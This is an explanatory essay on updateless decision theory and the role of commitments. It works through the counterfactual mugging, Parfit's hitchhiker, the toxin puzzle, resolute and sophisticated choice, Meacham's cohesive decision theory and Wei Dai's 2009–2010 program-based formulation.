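# Updateless Decision Theory and the Need for Commitments

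## What a commitment does and when an agent wants one

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice that grew out of discussions on the internet forum LessWrong in 2009. Under most theories of choice, an agent should take whichever act looks best given everything it now knows. Under UDT, it should find the plan that looked best by the beliefs it held before it learned anything relevant, and do what that plan prescribes for its current situation. The two approaches usually recommend the same act, and differ mainly when another party has acted on a guess about what the agent would do. People handle such cases with promises, contracts and other ways of binding themselves. Writers on UDT disagree about whether an updateless agent needs these, or whether being updateless is itself one very large commitment.

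A policy is a rule that gives an action for every observation the agent might make. For example, "take the umbrella if it rains, otherwise leave it" is a policy that covers two observations. The prior is the set of probabilities the agent assigns before it makes those observations. A policy's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. As LessWrong's reference article defines it, UDT selects the policy with the highest expected utility under the prior. An agent that judges its actions this way is called updateless, while an updateful agent judges them by beliefs revised on everything it has learned so far. A predictor is another party who forecasts the agent's choice and acts on the forecast.

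The two standard theories are both updateful. Evidential decision theory (EDT) rates an act by what it is evidence for. It values an act *a* at Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*), summed over the possible outcomes *o*, where P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of the outcome given that the agent does *a*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* credits this formula to Richard Jeffrey. Causal decision theory (CDT) rates an act by what it causes. One common version replaces P(*o* | *a*) with P(*o* | do(*a*)), the probability of the outcome if something set the act from outside and left everything earlier unchanged. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory* (2026) illustrates the difference with a lesion that causes both smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. EDT lowers the value of smoking because smoking is evidence of the lesion. CDT does not, because setting the act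 from outside leaves the probability of the lesion unchanged.

### The counterfactual mugging

The case that did most to motivate UDT comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which first set out UDT later that year, restated the case as a short computer program with the figures used here. An agent has $100. A predictor known to be honest tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for the $100. On tails, it gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads.

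If the predictor never errs, an agent whose policy is to pay ends with $0 on heads and $10,100 on tails, so its expected balance under the prior is ½ × 0 + ½ × 10,100 = $5,050. An agent whose policy is to refuse ends with $100 either way. Before the toss, paying looks about fifty times as good as refusing. After the agent sees heads, paying leaves it with nothing and refusing leaves it with $100, and no later round will make up the loss.

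Other versions have the same structure but swap the sides of the coin or change the sums. Nesov has the agent pay on tails and counts the gain over refusing, $4,950, instead of the final balance.

It helps to separate what the agent does on heads from what the predictor expects it to do. The expected balances, by the prior, are these:

| | Predictor expects payment | Predictor expects refusal |
| --- | --- | --- |
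| Agent pays on heads | $5,050 | $50 |
| Agent refuses on heads | $5,100 | $100 |

A favourable forecast is worth $5,000, and actually paying costs $50 (half a chance of losing $100). An agent does best if it refuses when the predictor expected it to pay, but a good predictor prevents that outcome. The predictor need not be perfect. Wei Dai requires only that choosing to pay make a favourable forecast sufficiently more likely. With his figures, paying breaks even when it raises that probability by one percentage point, since 1% of $5,000 is $50.

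Neither standard theory recommends paying once the coin shows heads. For CDT, handing over the money causes nothing good. For EDT it is not even good news, because the agent already knows that it is not in the branch with the $10,000. Both theories would have welcomed a chance to bind the agent earlier, but not at the same moments. LessWrong's article pictures the predictor as making a copy of the agent at some point and running the copy to get its forecast. A CDT agent that could bind itself before the copying would do so, because the forecast would then be an effect of its choice. After the copying, even with the coin still unseen, it would decline: it now regards the column of the table as fixed, and paying costs $50 in either column. An EDT agent would accept at any time until it saw the coin, since it treats its choice as evidence about the forecast whether or not the copy already exists.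 (All of this supposes that the agent is sure it is not itself the copy. An agent with some doubt on that point may have reason to pay under either theory.)

### Parfit's hitchhiker

The same problem arises without so strange a predictor in Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A selfish traveller is dying of thirst in a desert when an equally selfish driver stops. The driver will take the traveller to town only for $1,000, which the traveller would have to withdraw from a cash machine on arrival, and the driver is extremely good at telling from a face whether someone means what he says. LessWrong's *Parfit’s Hitchhiker* works through how different agents respond. A CDT agent knows that once in town it will reason that paying cannot put it back in the desert, so it cannot honestly say yes, and the driver leaves. An EDT agent also cannot honestly say yes, because in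 town it will already see that it is safe and will learn nothing new by paying. An updateless agent has "pay on reaching town" in its policy, so it says yes truthfully and lives. This holds even if the driver is a fairly poor judge of faces. If the traveller values survival at $1,000,000, a rise of a tenth of a percentage point in the chance of rescue is enough to cover the fare.

The hitchhiker who pays has received something for the money, but the agent who pays on heads in the mugging never will, because the reward lies in a branch that did not happen. LessWrong's article on the mugging describes this as a difference between "all-upside" and "mixed-upside" cases, and the intuition against paying is understandably stronger in mixed-upside cases. The same article describes a symmetric variant in which the predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then hands over $10,000 if the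 agent would have paid on the opposite result. In this variant, the agent that pays gains $9,900 on either result, while the agent that considers only its own branch gets nothing.

### Ways of binding oneself

An agent has a use for commitment when it expects to make a later choice that it would now like to prevent. Often it expects this because its preferences will change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a person who always plans to save for retirement but, as each opportunity to save comes near, prefers one more small indulgence. People who discount the future in this way may prefer $200 in a year and a week to $100 in a year, then take the $100 when it is a day away. Ulysses is a purer case, since he expects the sirens' song to make him want to stay on their island. In the mugging, however, the agent values money the same way before and after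 the toss. Only its information changes, and that is enough to make its later choice conflict with its earlier plan.

Agents can bind themselves in three ways. One is an outside device, which is anything outside the agent's will that removes a later option or penalizes it. Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he cannot stop for the Sirens. Nesov suggests a contract with a third party under which the agent forfeits $1,000 if it refuses the predictor's request. If the coin lands heads, refusing would then cost $1,000 and paying would cost $100, so even an updateful agent pays. Any forfeit above $100 would have the same effect.

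Self-modification changes the agent rather than its options. Before the toss, the agent rewrites its own decision procedure so that it will return "pay" if the coin lands heads and the request comes. For a computer program, this can mean literally editing the code. LessWrong's article on UDT says that dynamically inconsistent AI systems would have an incentive to self-modify, and describes doing so as inherently risky.

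With a resolution, the agent decides now how it will act later and keeps to that decision without any outside force. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* gives the example of telling oneself in the evening to get up early, and then getting up without feeling like it. The essay also proposes a single, all-encompassing resolution, the "great commitment", which is always to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to doing. In humans, the line between resolution and self-modification is not sharp because, as the essay points out, the brain is a physical system and thinking changes it. A workable test is whether the agent still sees a reason to refuse when the time comes, since it sees none after a thorough self-modification but may see one clearly after a resolution and still do what it resolved to do.

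Whatever its form, a commitment can fix the agent's own later act, and it can make others expect that act. Tying Ulysses to the mast does only the first, since the sirens do not care what he has planned and the ropes would hold even if only the crew knew of them. Threats show the second. In an example from LessWrong's article on UDT, Alice announces that she will hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her. Beating him would take effort and gain her nothing. She makes the threat so that Bob will expect the beating and leave her property alone, in which case she never has to carry it out.

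In the mugging, the table shows that fixing the act costs $50 in expectation, while being expected to pay brings in $5,000. If an agent signed Nesov's contract where the predictor could not learn of it, and the predictor therefore expected the agent to refuse, the agent would lose $50 in expectation and would have done better not to sign. A contract creates the expectation of payment more easily than a resolution does, because other people can inspect it. They can respond to a resolution only if they have some way of reading the agent, as the driver reads faces.

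### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Economists and philosophers classify updateful agents by how they handle the possibility that they will later change their minds. Suppose an agent hears about the mugging before the coin is tossed and before the predictor has examined the agent. Someone offers, for a $10 fee, to bind the agent to pay if the coin lands heads. The fee would come out of separate money.

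A naive agent assumes that it can follow any path through the decision and starts on the one that looks best now. It could take the contract and pay on heads, for an expected $5,040, or decline the contract and pay on heads anyway, for an expected $5,050, so it declines. When the coin lands heads, the agent solves the problem again and keeps its $100. Because the predictor foresaw this, the agent would have received no reward on tails, and the policy it actually follows is worth $100. If no contract is offered, the agent also plans to pay on heads and then doesn't.

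A sophisticated agent predicts its own later choices and plans around them. It knows it will refuse on heads if it is free to choose, so it compares $5,040 with the contract to $100 without it, and takes the contract. It would accept any fee below $4,950. If nobody offers a contract, it plans on refusing and then refuses.

A resolute agent revises its beliefs like the others but carries out the plan it adopted at the start. It declines the $10 contract because it will pay on heads without one. It expects $5,050 whether or not it is offered the contract. Philosophers have long disputed whether a rational agent can be resolute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sides with sophisticated choice, on the ground that choosing against one's present preferences to honour a plan seems to defy the notion of preference. But in an experiment that recorded both decisions and evaluations, Hey and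 Lotito (*Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*) classed most of their subjects as naive or resolute, with slightly more naive, and very few as sophisticated.

Whether the sophisticated agent counts as dynamically consistent depends on the definition. If dynamic consistency means carrying out later the plan one adopted earlier, the sophisticated agent has it, because it never adopts a plan it expects to abandon. The resolute agent has it too, but the naive agent does not. The sophisticated agent fails the stricter test in LessWrong's article, which counts an agent as inconsistent if, given the chance to commit early, it would strictly prefer a different choice from the one it would make in the moment. In the discussion under *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Wei Dai proposed calling what it lacks "self-endorsement", the property of choosing to keep one's own decision theory when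 one could switch to another. Before learning how the coin fell, a sophisticated agent would rewrite itself, if it could, into one that pays. How much of a fault this is depends on whether rationality makes any demands across time. In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni doubts that it does, on the view that a person at different times is not in principle a single decision-maker.

In Nesov's story, the agent learns of the game only after the coin has landed, so it had no chance to sign a contract, rewrite itself or form a plan about this particular coin. Nearly everyone agrees that an agent that can bind itself in advance should do so, but they disagree about what an agent that hasn't done so should do. A resolute agent has no plan to follow here, unless it once made a general resolution that covers the case. An updateless agent doesn't need an earlier plan. It works out which policy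 was best by its prior, even if it never considered the question before, and it pays. According to *The entangled dimensions of decision theory*, resoluteness concerns an agent's relation to an earlier plan, while updatelessness concerns the point of view from which the agent selects a policy.

LessWrong's article describes a UDT agent as behaving as if it had made every commitment it would have liked to make. If that is right, such an agent should have little reason to sign contracts, edit its own code or strengthen its resolve. But the clearest effect of behaving this way is to fix what the agent itself does, whereas the money in the mugging case and the rescue in the desert case depend on what someone else expects. The question is therefore whether an agent that always acts on the policy that is best according to its prior gains anything from an outside device, self-modification or a resolution.

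## Plans, resolutions and binding in philosophy up to 2010

Long before anyone proposed UDT, philosophers were arguing about plans that benefit an agent when it forms them but make it worse off when it carries them out. Most of their examples involve no coin flip. Philosophers disagreed about whether a rational agent can form such a plan and, if it can, whether it should carry it out.

### The toxin puzzle

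In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagined an eccentric billionaire who shows the agent a vial of toxin. Drinking it would make the agent painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The billionaire will pay the agent a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, the agent intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner checks for the intention. The agent doesn't have to drink the toxin to get the money, which would arrive hours before the time to drink.

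An agent that plans to take the million and leave the toxin does not intend to drink it, so the scanner detects no such intention. The agent also can't decide to intend now and change its mind after midnight, because someone with that plan doesn't have the intention either. It could solve the problem with an outside device, such as hiring a hitman to kill it if it fails to drink, or signing a contract that would give all its wealth to the political party it likes least. But Kavka's billionaire forbids all such arrangements, along with hypnosis and deliberate forgetting, so the agent can rely only on a resolution.

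Kavka doubted that the agent could form the intention to drink the toxin. He held that an intention is a disposition to act, based on reasons for the act. The prize gives the agent a reason to intend to drink but no reason to drink, so it cannot simply produce the intention, just as it could not believe something because someone had offered to pay for the belief. The scanner has the same role as the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, who reads faces. But the hitchhiker owes the driver something on arrival, while nobody cares whether the agent drinks the toxin, so any reason to drink has to come from the plan.

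### Gauthier on keeping an assurance

David Gauthier thought there could be such a reason. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) adapts David Hume's story of two farmers who would each do better by bringing in both harvests together than by working alone. One farmer's crops ripen next week and his neighbour's a week after that. The neighbour will help only if he expects help in return. The first farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so he has no reputation to protect, and he doesn't care about the neighbour. He is a poor liar, and the neighbour is a good judge of sincerity. If the farmer's reasons depend only on how his life will go from the moment of acting, he will have no reason to return the help once his own crops are in. He knows this, so he can't sincerely promise to help, and both men harvest alone.

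Gauthier's remedy was to assess whole courses of action. The farmer would gain most by giving a sincere assurance and then breaking it, but he cannot choose that course, because giving a sincere assurance includes intending to honour it. Of the courses he can choose, the best is to give the assurance and then help. That gives him a reason to help when the time comes, which he must treat as stronger than his reason to leave. Gauthier considered whether the farmer might give more weight to the whole course when he speaks and more to the immediate burden of helping a fortnight later. He answered that a farmer who foresaw this shift could not give a sincere assurance.

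This does not oblige an agent to keep every plan. *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?* (Mintoff, 2002) quotes a passage in which Gauthier makes a commitment binding only if the agent expects to do better by keeping it than it would have done by making no commitment. According to MacIntosh (2022), Gauthier also held that it is never rational to form an intention if acting on it would fail this test. The farmer passes the test because he is better off with a shared harvest than a solitary one, even after returning the help. The agent with the toxin also passes, since he ends up ill for a day but a million dollars richer, as does the hitchhiker who has reached town.

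Gauthier's test does not, however, require Alice to carry out a threat that has failed. If Bob steals from her anyway, beating him up leaves her worse off than if she had never made the threat. The test also seems not to require payment in the counterfactual mugging, the case that did most to motivate UDT. Once the coin has landed heads, an agent that pays has nothing, and it would have had $100 without any commitment.

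Parfit (2001) objected that the test still demands too much. Suppose a man has acquired a disposition to ignore threats, and it saved his life some time ago. Someone now threatens to blow him up unless he hands over a coconut. He has already gained more from the disposition than he is about to lose by it, so on Gauthier's view he should refuse and die. Parfit allowed that the view has some appeal for promises, where one has gained from being trustworthy. But his example makes it hard to accept that a past benefit always justifies a present loss.

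It is also unclear how forming an intention could create a reason. Howard Sobel, whom Mintoff quotes, thought that a Bayesian might call it magic. Sobel himself suggested that some people can make an act inevitable by sheer will, as if a woman who wanted to make sure she didn't answer the door could handcuff herself to the stove "all in her head". Mintoff replied that this would not be an intention, because an agent with an intention favours the act and could still change its mind, whereas someone in handcuffs may struggle against them and cannot reconsider them. Sobel's act of will is closer to self-modification than to resolution. The agent would get the million dollars only if the scanner wrongly classified an inability as an intention.

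### Resolute choice and the reply to it

Edward McClennen approached the same problem through sequences of choices. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, McClennen (1990) discussed the economist Robert Strotz's distinction between myopic (or naive) and sophisticated choice, and defended resolute choice as an alternative to both. He challenged separability, the assumption that an agent must choose at each point in a sequence as it would if the rest of the sequence were the whole problem. Under this assumption, earlier decisions don't count in themselves, because the agent has to approve its plan afresh at every step. McClennen concluded that being committed to a plan has no meaning under separability, and he rejected it.

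His main argument was that resolute agents do better by their own standards. Sophisticated agents avoid the traps that naive ones fall into, but only by buying outside devices or passing up ventures that they can't trust themselves to finish. The $10 contract in the mugging is a small example, because the sophisticated agent has to buy it and the resolute agent doesn't need it. A defender of separability can accept this and still deny that it gives the agent a reason to pay once it has seen heads, since a rational agent can lack a useful trait such as resoluteness.

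McClennen's resoluteness can be read in two ways. On the first reading, it is a power to commit oneself inwardly, and an agent without it is unfortunate, as Ulysses would have been without a rope, but not irrational. On the second, it is a way of evaluating options that takes into account how the agent arrived at its present choice and what it had planned. An agent could have either one without the other. A stubborn person might use the power to keep to a plan he now sees no reason for, while someone who judged options by the plan might be too weak-willed to follow it. McClennen also raised the possibility that an agent could be guided by what it would have resolved earlier if it had considered the matter. This makes sense only on the second reading, because the agent never made an inward commitment. Nesov's agent would need to be guided in this way, since it first hears of the game after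 the coin has landed.

A sophisticated chooser will reply that a plan it won't carry out is not an available option. In the mugging, such an agent expects to refuse to pay on heads unless something binds it, so it rules out "pay on heads, without a contract" before it compares plans.

Gauthier answered a version of this objection, which holds that harvesting alone is the best that a rational person with nothing to gain from helping can do. He replied that being rational does not limit what a person can do in the way that a lack of strength or talent does. In his view, an act is possible for a rational agent if the agent would, or at least might, perform it given sufficient reason. This seems right about the single act of helping, but it does not settle the dispute. The sophisticated agent predicts its actions from the reasons it expects to have later, so the plan is available if having planned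 an act can be a sufficient reason to do it, and the two sides already disagreed about whether it can.

### Satan's Apple

In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2003, published in *Mind* in 2004), Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne defended the standard view in cases where its results look worst. One case is Satan's Apple, given here with figures from Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010). Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on. He offers Eve the first piece after one minute, the second 30 seconds later, the third 15 seconds after that, and so on, so that he has offered her every piece by the end of the second minute. Each piece's value to her equals the fraction of the apple it makes up. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she loses her place in the Garden of Eden, which is worth 10 to her.

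Eve does better to take any given piece, whatever she does with the others. If she accepts only finitely many of the others, one more does no harm. If she accepts infinitely many, she loses the Garden anyway and might as well have the extra apple. The same reasoning applies to every piece, so she takes them all and ends with 1 − 10 = −9. Refusing every piece would have given her 0, and stopping after *n* pieces would have given her 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which is very close to 1 even for modest *n*.

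Arntzenius and colleagues say that Eve could ignore Satan's argument if she had to decide on the whole set at once. There is no best set, because adding a piece to any finite set improves it, but there are many good ones. Much the same holds if she decides piece by piece and can bind herself, since she can commit to taking the first million pieces and no more. But if she can't bind herself and is sure that her present choice has no influence on her later ones, they conclude that rationality requires her to take every piece. Announcing that she will stop at a million doesn't help, because piece 1,000,001 will look just as good when it arrives. Even binding has to be extremely firm. If she had an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece, she would take infinitely many with probability 1.

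To make this easier to accept, Arntzenius and colleagues replace Eve with an infinite line of advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece on her behalf. Adviser 37 knows that his choice won't affect the others, so he should advise her to take piece 37, and the same reasoning applies to every other adviser. An adviser who followed EDT might refuse his piece because refusing would be evidence that similar advisers were refusing theirs. Arntzenius and colleagues, who accept CDT, do not allow this reasoning.

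They argue that decision theory judges single choices, so an agent that has chosen rationally each time cannot be faulted, however badly the sequence turns out. In another of their cases, an agent pays a cent to swap one lottery ticket for another, has its memory of the first ticket's value erased, and pays a second cent to swap back. They grant that the agent could foresee a better sequence of choices, but hold that it could also foresee that this sequence was unavailable, given how its later self would rationally choose. In their view, such agents do badly because they cannot bind themselves, not because they reasoned badly.

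They do allow plans some role in rational choice. Fred wins a prize if he says "1" rather than "0" on infinitely many occasions, and on each occasion it makes no difference which he says. If forming an intention at the start would make him more likely to win, he is irrational not to form it. Fred can follow his plan without ever choosing an option he likes less, whereas Eve can follow her plan to stop only by turning down something she wants.

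### The Binding Principle and its costs

Meacham generalised this defence into what he called the Binding Principle: a counterintuitive result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. Binding here has to mean having extra options, each of which leads directly to the outcome of following some complete strategy. Willpower would not be enough, because if Eve's decision theory recommends taking each piece, a strong-willed Eve who follows the theory will take them all.

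The principle would change several other debates, including the argument from wealth. In Newcomb's problem, a nearly perfect predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. A second box always holds $1,000. EDT recommends taking one box and CDT recommends taking both, so followers of EDT usually leave richer. Defenders of CDT answered with cases in which followers of EDT also miss the million. Allan Gibbard and William Harper made both boxes transparent. Followers of either theory then take both boxes and get only $1,000, because the predictor foresaw this and left the other box empty.

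Arntzenius added an example with ten baseball games, in which the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each one. A bet on the Yankees gains $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox gains $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor announces whether the agent will win it. An EDT agent prefers the Red Sox whichever announcement it hears, because that bet has the larger prize if it wins and the smaller loss if it loses. It can expect to lose $7 over the ten games. A CDT agent ignores the announcements, bets on the Yankees every time and can expect to gain $7.

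Under the Binding Principle, neither case counts against EDT, because an EDT agent that could bind itself would do so before seeing the boxes or hearing the predictor. Binding doesn't always help CDT, though. If the predictor filled the boxes before the agent was born, nothing a CDT agent binds itself to can affect their contents, so it still takes both boxes and ends up with $1,000. The principle, which defenders of CDT introduced, therefore strengthens one of the main arguments against CDT.

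The principle helps CDT in other cases. In Death in Damascus, Death has predicted whether a man will be in Damascus or Aleppo and is waiting there. The more confident the man becomes that he will go to one city, the better the other looks to a causal reasoner. In Reed Richter's version, the man starts between the cities, an hour's walk from each, with five hours until jackals come out to eat him. If he follows CDT, he keeps turning back and wastes four hours in the desert. If he could bind himself, he would pick a city and walk there. Under the principle, neither this result nor the failure of both standard theories to recommend themselves in some cases would count against a theory.

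Meacham rejected the principle. He argued that Eve's problem differs from one in which she can bind herself, so her theory cannot be defended here by showing that it would serve her well if she could. Omniscience would also be useful, he pointed out, but nobody excuses a theory for giving bad advice to people who lack it. He accepted a weaker claim, that a theory is not at fault for a bad result if no theory could avoid it without binding. This would excuse the standard view only if every alternative also led to bad results for agents who cannot bind themselves, so he constructed one that does not.

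### Cohesive decision theory

Meacham's alternative recommends the act that the agent would have bound itself to by its initial beliefs. It scores each comprehensive strategy *S*, which gives an act for every combination of beliefs, utilities and options that the agent might have:

CoEU(*S*) = Σ *ic*(*w* : *S*) × *iu*(*w*)

The sum runs over possible worlds *w*. The function *iu* gives the agent's initial utilities, and *ic*(*w* : *S*) is its initial credence in *w* on the supposition that it follows *S*. One can read the supposition evidentially or causally, which yields two versions of the theory. The agent performs the act that a highest-scoring strategy prescribes for its present situation. In the counterfactual mugging, if the initial credences predate the toss, paying scores far higher than refusing on the evidential version, so the agent pays. A variant uses the agent's current utilities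 and an average over what it now thinks its initial credences might have been.

In Satan's Apple no strategy scores highest, so Meacham lets the agent follow any strategy that is nearly optimal. This permits Eve to stop after some large number of pieces but doesn't require her to, because for every piece some nearly optimal strategy has her accept it. If she picked a new strategy at each piece, she could still take them all. Meacham noted that the theories of Gauthier, McClennen and Michael Bratman can do more here, since they require an agent that has planned to stop at a certain piece to stop there. So a resolution could still help an agent that follows Meacham's rule settle on one of several acceptable strategies.

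He offered the theory mainly as a counterexample and addressed its independent interest only in a long footnote, number 34, which anticipates much of the later discussion of UDT. He explains there that the agent needs no willpower or foresight and need not have made any earlier plan or commitment, which sets the theory apart from Gauthier's and McClennen's. New evidence does not change how the agent ranks strategies, but it still affects what the agent does, because each strategy prescribes different acts for different states of belief.

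In the same footnote, Meacham considered the objection that an agent should do what looks reasonable by its current credences. He replied that the objection is circular if "reasonable" means maximizing expected utility in the standard way. This reply is fair, but as he said himself, it leaves the choice between the theories to intuitions about cases.

He also asked which credences count as initial. The agent's first beliefs seemed an arbitrary choice. He preferred the credences the agent ought to have with no evidence, but also mentioned those of an ideal subject in the agent's position. He then sketched a global version that assigns a strategy to every possible agent and scores the whole assignment by an objective prior. This would let different agents coordinate as one agent does with itself over time.

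Meacham's draft of May 2009 already argued against the Binding Principle, in the same year that Wei Dai set out UDT. Unlike UDT, Meacham's published theory has no account of the agent as an algorithm. In UDT, an agent's choice determines the output of a computation, so if a predictor runs the same computation, the choice also determines the forecast. Meacham's formula contains only the proposition that the agent follows a certain strategy. Any link between that proposition and the forecast has to come from the agent's initial credences, however one reads the supposition.

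Meacham acknowledged that his theory also has odd results. Under the evidential version, an agent should take only one of the two transparent boxes, even when he can see what is in both. Under both versions, an alcoholic who likes the company at his local bar should go there, because going and not drinking is the best strategy, although he expects that he will probably drink once there. The sophisticated chooser's warning about unavailable plans is persuasive in this case, because the alcoholic expects to fail and is not a fully rational agent whose reasons are in dispute. He would do well to stay at home or to find something that binds him.

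Andreou's later short book, *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, applies the case for resolve to outside commitment devices. If a rational agent can stick to a plan that conflicts with its current preferences, then spending resources on a device that removes or penalizes the alternatives may be "a needlessly roundabout route" to the same result. Agents would need such devices only to make up for irresoluteness, which would itself be irrational. Devices can also be hard to find and set up, and a habitual procrastinator may put off setting them up too.

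The argument depends on resoluteness being rational, which Arntzenius and colleagues would deny. When the benefit comes from someone else's cooperation, the argument also requires that person to recognize the resolve. Gauthier's farmer gets his harvest in because Gauthier stipulates that he is a poor liar and that his neighbour can tell when he is sincere.

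## Wei Dai's theory of 2009 and 2010: choosing a policy

Gauthier and McClennen asked whether having made a plan can give an agent a reason to carry it out. Wei Dai began by asking, as a designer would, which program an agent should be if it is a program. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, he asked readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm with access to its own source code. His answer does not rely on intentions, resolve, or earlier plans.

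### The first version, step by step

The agent is a program called S. Its input, X, is a string of bits that holds all its memories and sensory data, and its output, Y, is its decision. To compare Y with another output, Z, the agent works out what would follow if S returned each of them on input X.

Some of the consequences are direct. Any program that calls S with input X receives Y, and its later steps may depend on Y. Others are logical. If another program contains no copy of S but uses a subroutine S′ that always gives the same output as S, choosing S's output also settles what S′ returns. The choice can also have logical consequences through a weaker link, as when a subroutine returns only the first bit of S's output or agrees with S only on some inputs. A predictor that forecasts the agent by working through its reasoning is computing something linked to S in this way, so the agent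 can count the forecast among the consequences of its choice, even if the predictor made it years ago.

Wei Dai treats the physical world as also being a program, with S running somewhere inside it. The agent may not know which program describes its world, so its designer gives it a list, P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, and a utility function over the ways these programs might run. An execution history is a complete record of one program's run. When the agent receives X, it considers every combination of execution histories, one for each program, and estimates how probable that combination would be if S returned a given output on X. For each possible output, it multiplies each combination's probability by its utility and adds up the results. Then it returns the output with the highest total.

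The estimates come from what Wei Dai called a "mathematical intuition subroutine", which the agent needs because it can't work out every consequence of a computation. Its uncertainty about which world it is in is separate. If its preferences about one program don't depend on what happens in another, it can represent this uncertainty by giving each program a weight. These weights serve as its prior and stay the same whatever it observes.

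### The mugging as a program

Wei Dai's program for the counterfactual mugging, slightly simplified, looks like this:

```
world(coin):
    balance = 100
    if coin is heads, and S("heads") = pay:
        subtract 100 from balance
    if coin is tails, and forecast(S, "heads") = pay:
        add 10,000 to balance
```

The program calls S only in the heads branch. In the tails branch, it calls the predictor's forecasting function, which returns a guess about what S would do on input "heads".

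Suppose S now receives "heads". It rates each output, "pay" or "refuse", by averaging the balance after the heads run and the balance after the tails run. The calculation is the familiar one, except that S has to judge the predictor's accuracy by examining the forecasting function.

A Bayesian agent that saw heads would set the probability of the tails run to zero and rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one. Wei Dai's procedure does not do this. It uses the observation "heads" only to identify the input for which the agent is choosing an output. The tails run keeps its weight of one half, and it affects the choice because the forecast in that run depends on S("heads").

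The agent can leave out the many runs that do not depend on its choice. Let *w*ᵢ be the weight on program *i*, and let *u*ᵢ(Y) be the expected utility of its run if S returns Y on X. The agent looks for the Y that maximizes Σ *w*ᵢ *u*ᵢ(Y). A program that never calls S with X, and has no logical link to what S returns on X, contributes the same amount for every Y, so dropping it does not change the ranking. Neither does dividing the rest of the sum by the total weight of the remaining programs. If those programs are exactly the ones in which the agent receives X, the result is the expected utility by its updated probabilities, and the agent chooses as a Bayesian would. The agent's choice can differ from a Bayesian's when a program in which the agent never receives X still depends on what S would return on X, as the tails run does.

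### The urn

Wei Dai's second example has no predictor. An urn holds five red and five white balls, and someone draws them one by one without replacement. Before each draw, S receives the list of colours so far and returns a probability *p* that the next ball will be red. It then scores log₂ *p* if the ball is red and log₂(1 − *p*) if the ball is white. These scores are never above zero, and a confident wrong answer scores far below it. The agent aims to maximize its total score, averaged over all the orders in which the balls might come out.

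When the list contains a single red ball, S's answer matters only in the orders that begin with red. S never receives this list in the other orders, so they add only a constant to the score. The next ball is also red in four ninths of the orders that begin with red, and the average logarithmic score is highest when the answer equals the true frequency, so the best answer is 4/9. By the same reasoning, the best answer for any list is the number of red balls left divided by the number of balls left, which is also the answer a Bayesian would give.

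In Wei Dai's sample run, the first two balls were red, the next two white, the next three red and the last three white. The agent answered 1/2, 4/9, 3/8, 3/7, 1/2, 2/5 and 1/4, then 0 for the last three draws, when no red balls remained. Its total score was about −7.98. An agent that ignored the draws and answered 1/2 every time would have scored −10. So an updateless agent uses evidence as fully as other agents do.

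Some readers still suspected that the theory throws information away. Commenting on *Another attempt to explain UDT*, a November 2010 post by the forum member cousin_it, one objected that "propagating ignorance forward seems unwise", and that a blackjack player has no need to think about the cards he drew in other universes. Another replied that an agent following UDT uses evidence to identify what its decision affects, possibly in several universes, rather than to learn about one universe. At an honest blackjack table, both approaches lead to the same play because the other hands only add a constant. They could lead to different play if the casino had set the player's stakes by predicting how he would play a bad hand. The objector also thought that caring about one's reputation would handle such cases more simply, but that works only when people meet again, and in the mugging they do not.

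In *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010), AlephNeil, another forum member, described how far the agreement with Bayesian updating extends. A single player that forgets nothing can update at each move, work backwards from the end, and lose nothing by it if the game is sure to end and everything else that happens is chance. Updating can go wrong if the player may forget where it is and return to a situation it can't tell apart from an earlier one. It can also go wrong if the game contains what AlephNeil called "telepathic robots", which respond to what the player would do in a situation whether or not the player ever gets there. The predictor in the mugging is one of these. AlephNeil suggested treating its forecast as a move by the player itself, made with the same information as in the real decision. The mugging then becomes a game in which the player moves whichever way the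 coin lands and must make the same move either way.

### Two copies that must choose differently

In the theory's first version, the agent chooses one output for the input it has received. Wei Dai had assumed that such an agent would follow the best overall policy, because it considers how its choice is linked to the choices of other instances of itself. In February 2010 he published a counterexample.

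A predictor tells the agent that it has just been copied and that the copies are numbered 1 and 2. This copy is number 1. Each copy must choose A or B without talking to the other. If they choose differently, each gets $10. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

On input 1, the agent needs to know what S returns on input 2 to work out what would follow from returning A. One possibility is that S(1) = A implies S(2) = A. By symmetry, S(1) = B then implies S(2) = B, so the agent expects no money from either choice, which can't be right because $10 is available. The other possibility is that S(1) = A implies S(2) = B. By symmetry, S(1) = B then implies S(2) = A. Both options look equally good, so the agent might as well return A. But the copy with the number 2 reasons in the same way and also returns A, so neither gets paid.

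A designer could make the first version work by writing a suitable mathematical intuition. An agent given input 1 would be certain that the other copy returns B, and an agent given input 2 would be certain that the other copy returns A. Copy 1 would then choose A, copy 2 would choose B, and both would be paid. But the designer would have decided in advance which copy should do what, and the theory was supposed to work that out.

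Wei Dai's repair was to have the agent set its input aside at first. It lists every input-output mapping, or policy, that it could implement. It rates each mapping as a whole, picks the best, and only then looks up the entry for the input it received. For the two copies there are four mappings:

| Output on input 1 | Output on input 2 | Each copy receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
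| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

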